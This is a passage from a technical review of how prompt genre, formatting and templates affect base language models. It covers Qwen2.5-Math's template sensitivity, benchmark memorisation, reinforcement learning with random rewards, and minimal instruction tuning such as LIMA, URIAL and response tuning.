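However, perplexity measures genre only indirectly. It reflects how probable the prompt is overall, while the genre account concerns how probable each genre is given the prompt. A prompt can be ordinary language and still appear mostly in documents without answers, as the request to explain the moon landing did.

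On average, OPT-175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most predictable prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones, though chance alone would give fewer than one. So which prompts are ordinary language is largely the same for both models, but which ones work differs much more. Choosing the three most predictable prompts beat the average handwritten prompt by 1.8 points with OPT-175B and 2.3 with Bloom, but it did 12.5 points worse with Bloom on AG News.

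### Worked examples with wrong answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested which parts of a few-shot prompt matter. Five of the six models were base models: GPT-2 Large, GPT-J, GPT-3, and two from Meta with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The sixth, MetaICL, was GPT-2 Large with extra training on tasks laid out as worked examples. The tests used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt.

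The first experiment replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so a glowing review might be marked "negative". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Evidently, the models had not been learning from the examples which label belongs to which text.

The next experiments varied the layout of the examples. Prompts that listed only texts or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. Prompts that paired the texts with random English words as labels did much better. With GPT-J, these prompts retained 87% of the benefit of correct examples in classification and 75% in multiple choice.

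Those two percentages come from an unusual scoring method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable instead of the label most probable after the text. Under the usual method, random English words scored 5 to 16 points lower than random labels from the right set. So it helps to show the model the possible labels as well as the layout.

On the genre account, the layout of an answer key shows that a label comes next even if the answers are wrong. But GPT-J also benefited from examples that paired texts with random English words, which don't resemble any established genre. Repeating a pattern is enough to explain that benefit. Correct labels also matter. GPT-J's classification scores fell by nearly 10% when every label was wrong, and by nearly 14 points on one set of financial texts when the labels were random.

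### Instructions about fish stock

If the instruction helps to identify the document, an irrelevant instruction should lower the model's score. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on RTE, a task where the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. They wrote more than 30 templates before running their main tests. Relevant templates asked whether one could infer the statement from the passage. Misleading templates asked something else, such as whether the passage was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated sentence between the passage and the statement, such as a warning that boiling bonito flakes too long makes the stock too strong. Null templates added no words.

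With 16 worked examples, GPT-3 did about equally well with apt, misleading and irrelevant templates. It did clearly worse only with the null templates, scoring below 50%. T5 and ALBERT, which also had no instruction tuning, learned as quickly with irrelevant templates as with apt ones. However, the researchers trained those models on the examples, which changed their weights. GPT-3 is the only base model in the study that they prompted without further training.

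The answer words affected accuracy more than the instruction did. When ALBERT was trained on 32 examples, reversing the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points.

These results count against the idea that a prompt has to form one coherent document. They count less against the weaker claim that genre cues help, because sixteen examples with the same layout already show that every item ends in "yes" or "no". Gao and colleagues likewise found that a web address added little once a prompt contained five examples. A prompt with no examples would be a better test, but GPT-3 scored barely above chance on such prompts, whatever the template.

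Punctuation may also explain why the fish stock template worked. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect on irrelevant templates but not on apt ones. A question mark is a good sign that "yes" or "no" could come next, whatever the sentence before it means.

Instruction tuning made the wording matter more in one case. When given no examples, T0++, a version of T5 tuned on a large collection of tasks, was the only model whose scores differed between all the template categories. Even so, it scored 78% with a template about whether the passage was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the apt templates.

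### Recent measurements

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of tuned models. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between worked examples, and tried 30 alternatives. The table gives the best and worst scores of five tuned models from 2024 on MMLU, the 57-subject test.

| Model | Best separator | Score | Worst separator | Score |
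| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | newline | 52.0% | & | 33.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ! | 60.2% | ? | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ! | 65.0% | # | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ! | 80.2% | ) | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | @ | 78.6% | ? | 33.0% |

Exam questions normally start on a new line, so genre could explain why a newline works well between questions. But GPT-4o did best with "@" between questions, which genre can't explain because no exam uses that layout.

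Su and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to specify in the prompt which character separated the examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%. Some of the difficulty was probably in telling where one example ended and the next began. A model could have this trouble with the layout even after correctly identifying the document as an exam.

Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to prompt format. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), changing the format of the answer options shifted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by up to 7.8 points, more than it did for smaller ones. The Phi-3 models scored close to zero with some formats.

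Evidence on recent base models is scarce. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) offers the closest comparison, using an index of sensitivity to spelling errors, rewording and changes of format. Ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive than their base versions, and it did so for Llama-3-8B on every dataset. According to the overview in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity. If format sensitivity came mainly from uncertainty about the genre, tuning a model to treat every prompt as a request should have reduced it.

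### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A model may give the right answer in words that the scoring software doesn't recognise. They also count ranking answers by probability as rigid, because the model can't answer in its own words.

Researchers ran seven tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Using the judge made the biggest difference for Gemma-2 on the ARC Challenge science questions. When its answers were scored by ranking the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. The order of the four open models also became much more stable,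 with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The judge made almost no difference on mathematics problems, where the ordinary scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions. An older tuned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed the same drop in variation as newer ones, so better models don't fully explain the improvement. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found that, in 140,000 outputs from four tuned models, much of the effect of format on accuracy came from whether software could extract an answer at all.

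Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They reached the same verdict under every template for 86% of the ARC Challenge questions but only 52% of those on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Overall, 27% of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once.

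Hua and colleagues tested no base models, and their explanation may not fully apply to them. A judge can recognise a correct answer in unexpected words, but it can't mark an output correct if it contains no answer, such as another question. Sclar and colleagues found that such failures were common. When outputs were scored by matching, a model's accuracy correlated with the share of its outputs that gave any valid option, right or wrong. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the two smaller LLaMA-2 models and about 0.93 for Falcon-7B.

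The objection to ranking is also weaker for the base-model results. Some of Hua and colleagues' templates asked for a full sentence such as "I have chosen option B", which makes a bare letter an unlikely continuation. Sclar and colleagues always included a worked example that showed the form of the answer, so ranking should have been fairer there. The reversed scores in the stereotype task suggest that ranking could still mislead, and base models' scores also depend on whether the test ranks option letters or completed sentences. Rescoring the base models' outputs with a judge would show how much of the spread remains.

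### The part genre explains

Genre best explains whether a base model gives the right kind of answer at all. Squaring the correlations above suggests that the rate of valid answers accounts for 41% to 58% of the variation in LLaMA-2's accuracy under matching, and about 87% of the variation in Falcon-7B's. Genre's share must be smaller than these rough upper limits, because they include differences between tasks, and a stray separator could also stop a model from answering.

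Genre probably also explains some of the effect of wording, since more familiar phrasings tend to work better. It explains very little of the difference in scores when the model is choosing among valid options and only a space, a colon or a capital letter has changed. Those differences vary between models trained on the same text, and can reverse when the scoring method changes. Answer-word bias, tokenization and nearly tied options are more likely causes.

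None of these studies varied genre and surface form independently in a base model. Hua and colleagues came closest, using tuned models that read a story and answered a question about it. Their templates presented the task as a crime tale, a game show, a legal deposition or a fairy tale, and the scores hardly changed when the judge graded the answers. But every template ended with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", so the strongest cue to what came next was always present. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) similarly separates the effects of structure and syntax, but it concerns how developers should lay out instructions and reference material.

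A direct experiment could put the same question into four kinds of document: an exam with an answer key, a help forum, an interview, and a worksheet without answers. Each document would have eight versions, covering every combination of colons or dashes after labels, capitals or lower case, and one or two blank lines. The researchers would also test the question alone, since the Qwen2.5 maths models do best without a template. Before running any model, they would show the prompts to readers and check that the readers name the same kind of document whatever the formatting.

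The average score for genre g and surface form s then splits into four parts:

score(g, s) = m + G_g + S_s + I_gs

where m is the overall average, G_g is the effect of the genre, S_s is the effect of the surface form, and I_gs is whatever depends on the particular combination. The genre account predicts a large G and a small S. A large I would be ambiguous, because a dash might be normal in interviews and rare in exams. Using a model with public training text would help here, since the researchers could count how often an answer follows each combination.

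Researchers should record whether the model answers separately from whether the answer is right, because genre may affect only whether it answers. They should also run every prompt with and without worked examples. If examples work partly by showing the model what kind of document it is reading, adding five should shrink G, but punctuation could matter as much as before.

Finally, the experiment needs at least two models that share an architecture and training text but start from different random weights. If adding a colon to the prompt raises one model's score and lowers the other's, the frequency of colons before answers in that text can't explain the difference.

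## Qwen2.5 maths models that answer best without a template

In September 2024, Alibaba released the Qwen2.5-Math models, which are base models for mathematics. They answer plain questions very reliably, whereas GPT-3 did so only some of the time. They do worse when the question is in a template, even though a template seems to supply the cues that GPT-3 lacked.

Researchers found this while studying reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without instruction tuning. Many groups then tried the method on smaller models, usually from the Qwen2.5 family. To measure how much the training had added, they needed the base model's score for comparison, and that score depended heavily on the prompt.

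### Which models answer a bare question

In a pilot study, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that several base models already wrote phrases like "check again" in their solutions, a habit others had credited to reinforcement learning. In a fuller 2025 study, they gave 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, to six base models: three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from DeepSeek, and Llama-3.1-8B.

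The models received the questions in three formats. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, introduces a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons before answering, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. Qwen's template uses the conversation markers of its tuned models and adds an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The third format was the question alone.

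Another language model then judged whether each output tried to answer the question. Incomplete or incorrect solutions counted as attempts, but irrelevant text did not. The Qwen2.5 models attempted every question without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models needed the R1 template to answer well, which is what we would expect if a transcript makes a reply the most likely continuation. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by far the largest of the six, answered least often without a template, so size alone doesn't make a base model treat a question as a request.

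### Scores with and without a template

Liu and colleagues also measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B got the right answer on five maths benchmarks.

| Prompt | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Question alone | 38.2% |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 0.0% |

Dropping Qwen's own template improves the score by 44% in relative terms. People often cite 60%, but that figure compares the bare question with a few-shot prompt containing four worked examples. The score rises from 23.8% with the few-shot prompt to 38.2% with the bare question, a gain of 14.4 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms.

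The next table breaks down two of these averages and adds the scores of a model that Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Qwen's template | Question alone | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| AMC | 38.6% | 45.8% | 62.7% |
| MATH-500 | 50.6% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva Math | 9.9% | 21.3% | 30.1% |
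| OlympiadBench | 16.6% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| Average | 26.5% | 38.2% | 51.4% |

The published table gives a score of 0.2 for the bare question on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems a year, but this must be a misprint for 20.0. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can't score 0.2%, and that value would lower the average to 34.2%. A score of 20.0%, or six correct answers, gives the stated average of 38.2%.

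The model almost certainly still had its mathematical ability when it scored zero with the R1 template. It solves 69% of the MATH-500 problems from the question alone, so it should get a few right under any prompt that leads to readable solutions. Either it wasn't producing solutions or the scoring software couldn't find the answers in them, and the average score alone doesn't show which.

The low score with four worked examples is harder to explain by genre. Four solved questions clearly signal that another solution comes next, but Liu and colleagues had found that the model answers bare questions without examples. The examples must therefore have made the solutions worse or harder to score, rather than more frequent. A prompt can evidently affect how well a base model solves a problem as well as whether it attempts one.

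Another laboratory found the same advantage for the bare question in a larger, general-purpose base model. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B clearly did best with no template.

### Questions joined to their answers

Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers included text in pretraining that joined questions directly to their answers, with no speaker labels or headings. If so, a bare maths question is a strong genre cue for these models, and in the mixture formula it puts nearly all the weight on documents in which a worked solution follows. A heading about a user and an assistant shifts some of that weight to other documents, where the model may have seen much less careful mathematics.

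Alibaba hasn't released the training text, so nobody outside the company can count such documents. It has said that it used an earlier tuned maths model to generate material for Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining. That model could easily have produced problems with solutions, so the hypothesis is plausible, but this doesn't show how the text was laid out.

Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model that is poor at mathematics. They took a version further pretrained on mathematical web pages and trained it on questions joined to their answers. Then they applied reinforcement learning with the R1 template to the original model, the web-page version and the question-answer version.

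| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Mathematical web pages | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Web pages, then joined questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The model trained on joined text started near zero and finished far ahead. If the starting scores also used the R1 template, this model resembles Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored zero with that template despite being good at mathematics. But the joined text also gave the model more practice at solving problems, which could explain its higher final score. Scoring the model on bare questions before reinforcement learning would test the hypothesis more directly.

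### Reinforcement learning as template repair

In the reinforcement learning used here, the model writes a group of solutions to each question, and software gives a reward of 1 to those with the correct final answer and 0 to the rest. Each solution then gets an advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. This method is called GRPO, and Liu and colleagues used a variant without the division by σ.

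They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompt formats. The starting scores were very different, but with suitable questions all three runs reached about 40%. The model's weights are the same with and without the template, so it is too strong to say, as they do, that the template "destroys" the model's ability to solve problems and reinforcement learning then rebuilds it. But they are right that researchers who measure the starting score with a badly matched template will credit the training with recovering an ability that the model already had.

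Reinforcement learning raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 24.9 points compared with its score using Qwen's template, but by 13.2 points compared with its score on the bare question. For the smaller model, the gains are 17.9 and 9.0 points. So removing the template could account for roughly half of the gain over the template score.

The choice of training questions also mattered more when the template was a poor match. With the R1 template, a narrow set of questions lowered the final score. With Qwen's template, the best final score came from training on GSM8K, primary-school word problems much easier than the test questions. Those problems can't have taught the model competition mathematics, so they presumably reinforced ways of solving problems that it had learned in pretraining.

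Papers at the time often underestimated the starting model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than Qwen's own releases or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested base model. The problems included unsuitable prompts, software that missed correct answers, and limits on output length. However, some of Qwen's official scores use few-shot prompts, so they aren't always directly comparable with scores from prompts containing only the question.

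### Had Qwen memorised the tests?

A bare question might also work well because the model has seen that exact question before. If the training text included a web page with the problem and its solution, the problem's wording would lead the model to recall the solution, and a template in front could interfere with that recall.

There is good evidence that this happened with some benchmarks. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of each problem and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word. In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. It could only have produced the rest of the question from memory. Llama-3.1-8B turned the same opening into a different question in the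 style of a multiple-choice exam, with five answer options, then picked one.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the end of a problem exactly after reading the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

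Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also answer 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of their text. Its ability to complete problems disappears on two benchmarks released after the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

But memorisation can't easily explain the whole benefit of removing the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the Minerva problems, yet in Liu and colleagues' tests its score on them rose from 9.9% to 21.3% without the template, or about 31 more correct answers out of 272. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained much less, rising from 12.5% to 15.1%. However, a model that can't recite a problem may still have seen it, perhaps only once or in different words.

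The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning in Qwen's answers to unfinished problems, and inferred that the training text included benchmark problems with detailed solutions. Training on many such examples could teach a model some particular solutions and also a general habit of following a maths question with a solution. The MATH-500 results probably reflect both, while the Minerva results probably reflect mostly the habit.

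The test of whether models answer at all does especially little to rule out memorisation. The pilot study took its 500 questions from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately train on, and the fuller study appears to have used the same ones. Repeating the test with newly written questions would show whether Qwen still answers every one.

### Training with random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly restores what a template has suppressed, it might not need correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with uninformative or wrong rewards. One version gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Another rewarded only solutions that reached a particular wrong answer. All training and testing in the main experiments used Qwen's default prompt.

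The table compares the MATH-500 results with the same model's scores under different prompts. The score for the question alone comes from Liu and colleagues. Their score with Qwen's template was within about a point of Shao and colleagues' score.

| Prompt or training | MATH-500 score | Changed the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | no |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | no |
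| Long instructions about the form of the answer | 61.6% | no |
| Answer made to begin "Let's solve this using Python." | 64.4% | no |
| Latin placeholder text before the question | 68.8% | no |
| Question alone | 69.0% | no |
| Reward for any answer in a box | 63.2% | yes |
| Random rewards | 70.8% | yes |
| Reward for a wrong answer | 73.5% | yes |
| Reward for the model's most common answer | 76.5% | yes |
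| Reward for the correct answer | 78.5% | yes |

Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, which surprised many people, but deleting the prompt raised it by about as much. Wu and colleagues also conclude from their own runs that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. With correct rewards, the model scored nearly ten points higher than it had on the bare question.

The placeholder text was "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use to fill a page. It beat every maths prompt that Shao and colleagues tried, which no plausible theory of genre predicts. It probably helped the model mainly by replacing an instruction that was hurting its performance. The share of answers that software could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, too little to explain a gain of 19.4 points. Other irrelevant text didn't always help, which suggests that the model is also sensitive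 to surface details.

#### Solutions that look like code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain from random rewards to the model's tendency to write Python. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output, often correctly to many decimal places. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with uninformative or wrong rewards, over 90% of solutions contained code. Averaged across reward types, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from prose to code.

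Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how far training pushes a token's probability from its old value. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. If the advantage is positive, training stops pushing the probability up once ρ passes 1.2, and if it is negative, training stops pushing it down once ρ falls below 0.8. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average as long as ρ stays between these limits. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes remain. A token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. Over many steps, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do.

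When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped on average, though some runs improved by chance. Code isn't the whole explanation either, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when they withheld rewards from any solution containing Python. Rewarding solutions for not repeating themselves also helped.

The code habit also depends on how a question is worded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing code when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in a problem. When they retold the same problem as a story, it identified the underlying question correctly but solved it in prose. They suspect that code appears when a question resembles training problems that came with code solutions. These are only a handful of examples, but they fit the genre account, which predicts that the wording of a standard competition problem leads to the sort of solution that usually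 follows it.

Starting the answer with the sentence about Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points but lowered that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its solutions but did better without code.

#### Memory, habit or general ability

Wu and colleagues think random rewards mainly help the model retrieve memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training text, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues similarly found that most of the benefit of uninformative rewards vanished on AIME 2025.

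However, besides being new, random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in requiring many exact calculations and hardly any choice of method. A model therefore has less to gain from switching to a better kind of solution, so failure on random arithmetic doesn't show that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory.

More recent evidence makes a purely memory-based explanation less likely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train a version of the open model OLMo-2 on prompts whose question was a string of random tokens. When the prompts also included an instruction to solve the maths problem and the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

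These prompts contained no problem for the model to remember, so the instruction and labels must have been enough to make it write something like a maths solution, which training then reinforced. This is probably the best evidence in the dispute that a genre cue can elicit a general way of working. However, the experiment doesn't separate the influence of the instruction from that of the labels, and it shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen.

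*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the cause of these gains as an open question. It lists strengthened code habits, memorised benchmarks and the model's general strength as competing explanations, and notes that the studies used different prompts, models and limits on training.

Reinforcement learning can still raise scores well above what the base model gets without a template. Hu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B with no template, its best prompt, so their comparison avoids the inflated gains described above. It scored 8.3% on AIME 2025, while DAPO-32B, which others had trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored 32.9%. Even with eight attempts at each problem, the base model found a correct answer to only 27.9% of them. A better prompt might narrow this gap.

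The two models nevertheless wrote similar solutions, working through problems in formal steps and seldom using words like "wait" or "alternatively". Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model much more reliable without much changing the kind of solution it wrote.

### What counts as a base model

Qwen2.5-Math is a base model by the usual definition, but that label refers to a stage in the developers' process, and we can infer little from it about the pretraining text. If that text included many questions with answers, the model has already had much of the training that instruction tuning provides.

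Some developers add such text deliberately. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) extends the reading exercises of Cheng and colleagues by replacing pattern matching with a language model trained to write instructions and responses based on a given document. This model produced 200 million pairs covering more than 40 types of task. Base models trained on the documents and pairs together did better than models trained on the documents alone, and gained more from later instruction tuning. After further pretraining of this kind, Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat the 70-billion-parameter version on tests in specialist fields.

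*FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and trains models from scratch on only instructions and answers, with no ordinary documents. It collected about 18 million templates from real users' questions and requests, matched them to web documents, and filled them in to produce instructions with answers drawn from the text. The resulting models gave better free-form responses than models trained in the usual way on the same number of tokens.

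The genre account explains this easily, because an answer follows every instruction in such a training set, so a model doesn't learn from it to continue "Explain how tides work" with another task. But the improvement could also come from better training text, since turning a web page into an answer removes menus, advertisements and other clutter. Question-and-answer pairs also resemble many benchmarks, which makes it harder to compare models fairly.

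An experiment on genre would benefit from versions of one model from before and after its developers added instruction data. The American company Arcee released something close to this in January 2026 with its Trinity Large model. One checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, is called TrueBase and comes from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before the model had received any instruction data. The other comes from the end of pretraining, at 17 trillion tokens, after the full pretraining recipe.

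If the later checkpoint answered bare questions much more often, instruction data would be a likely reason, but so would 7 trillion more tokens of training. The earlier checkpoint may also have seen instructions, since recent web text includes chatbot conversations. A useful comparison would give both checkpoints newly written questions, alone and in a transcript, and record how often each checkpoint answers. Instruction data should raise the answering rate mostly for the bare questions, because the transcript already makes a reply likely. A general improvement in ability should have more effect on the share of answers that are correct.

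## Instruction following from very small changes

A base model can learn to answer questions from question-and-answer pairs in its pretraining text, but it doesn't need them. Researchers have found several changes, some tiny, that make an ordinary base model follow instructions. The genre account predicts this, because it takes little information to pick out one kind of document among many. But a small change might also work for reasons unrelated to genre, such as stopping the model from repeating itself.

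### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In the mixture formula, this would mean that tuning changes the genre weights, p(g|x), but not the model's abilities within each genre.

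If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues instruction-tuned Meta's LLaMA-65B on just 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. They took 400 of these from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. So three quarters of the data came from genres in which a response already follows a request, much like the reference books that talkie's makers used.

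The researchers also made the responses more uniform in style. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that contained "I" or "my" or referred to other answers, and changed the usual wikiHow opening, "This article", to "The following answer".

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its tuning data, and judged 45% of the responses excellent and 20% failures.

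These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A model might learn something new from 1,000 examples, especially if it is already good at related tasks. LIMA was also compared only with other tuned models, so the study doesn't show how well the original LLaMA would have done with a good prompt.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes a model's predictions token by token. They generated responses to 1,000 queries with the tuned version of Llama-2-7B, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

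On average, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also ranked first by the base model, and another 14.5% were ranked second or third. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only about 5 to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember". The words that carried the facts mostly ranked first in both models. For example, in an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

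The two models differed most at the start of a response. When the response already began with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model answered fluently. We would expect this if the opening words show the model what kind of document it is continuing.

However, the method helps the base model a lot, because at every position the base model reads text that the tuned model has written. Much of any text, such as the end of a long word, is also easy to predict from what comes before. It would be useful to know how often the base model agrees with answers written by people.

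A small share of tokens can also make a large difference. The tuned model's responses averaged 247 words, or roughly 370 tokens, so 8% is about 30 tokens per response. A different choice at any of them could change the text that follows.

### A fixed prompt in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a prompt called URIAL. It opens by describing what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and it asks for helpful, detailed and safe answers. It then gives three sample exchanges under the headings "Query" and "Answer". One asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, one asks how a detective can get a confession legally, and one asks about renewable energy. The sample answers begin with a greeting. Two of them give numbered lists, and the third politely refuses. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays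 the same for every query.

GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The table gives some of the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Engagement | Safety | Average of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, headings but no examples | 3.05 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
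| Base, examples similar to each query | 3.98 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Tuned by Meta | 4.10 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

With stronger base models, URIAL beat the official tuned versions, scoring 4.63 against 4.44 on Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 on Llama-2-70B. With only one example, Llama-2-70B scored 4.62.

The plain examples already show that an answer follows each query, yet they raise the average only from 2.90 to 3.18, so most of URIAL's advantage must come from the style of its examples and from the opening description. More than half of the improvement over plain examples is in safety and engagement. URIAL may select a narrower kind of document, conversations with a polite and cautious assistant. Another possibility is that GPT-4 favours answers that look like its own, since Lin and colleagues modelled the examples on the habits of ChatGPT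 and similar models. The researchers also say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

### Training on responses without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested more directly what a base model lacks. Instruction tuning normally minimises the average of

−log p(response | instruction)

so the model learns from both the response and its connection to the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues left the user's turn empty and minimised

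−log p(response | empty turn)

instead. They call this response tuning. The model learns what good responses look like, but nothing in its training shows which instruction any of them answers. John Hewitt writes in his blog post on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that he expected a nonsense model and ran the experiment just to make sure.

The training data was LIMA's 1,030 examples, including some dialogues that Zhou and colleagues had added. The base models were Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. OLMo's developers had not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining text. The researchers used AlpacaEval, in which another language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for length. They compared each model with a version of itself that had received ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. If the two were equally good, each would win 50% of the time.

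The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of its comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. So including instructions in the tuning data helped a little, but most of the benefit of tuning came without them.

Two features of the data could have helped the models learn to follow instructions. The prompts contained the labels "user" and "assistant", which might have cued the model to answer. When the researchers used the labels "A" and "B" instead, the response-tuned Llama still won 41.8% of the time. Nearly a tenth of LIMA's responses also begin by restating the instruction, which would let a model learn part of the connection between instructions and responses. After GPT-4 rewrote those responses, OLMo won 43.3% of the time.

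The base model's 2.4% win rate probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. Hewitt and colleagues put the test questions inside chat labels with unusual punctuation, and found that base models tended to repeat this formatting. URIAL's results suggest that the base model would have won more often with a better prompt. Part of the increase to 43.3% therefore comes from overcoming an unsuitable template, as with the Qwen2.5 maths models.

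### Ranking the right answer first without giving it

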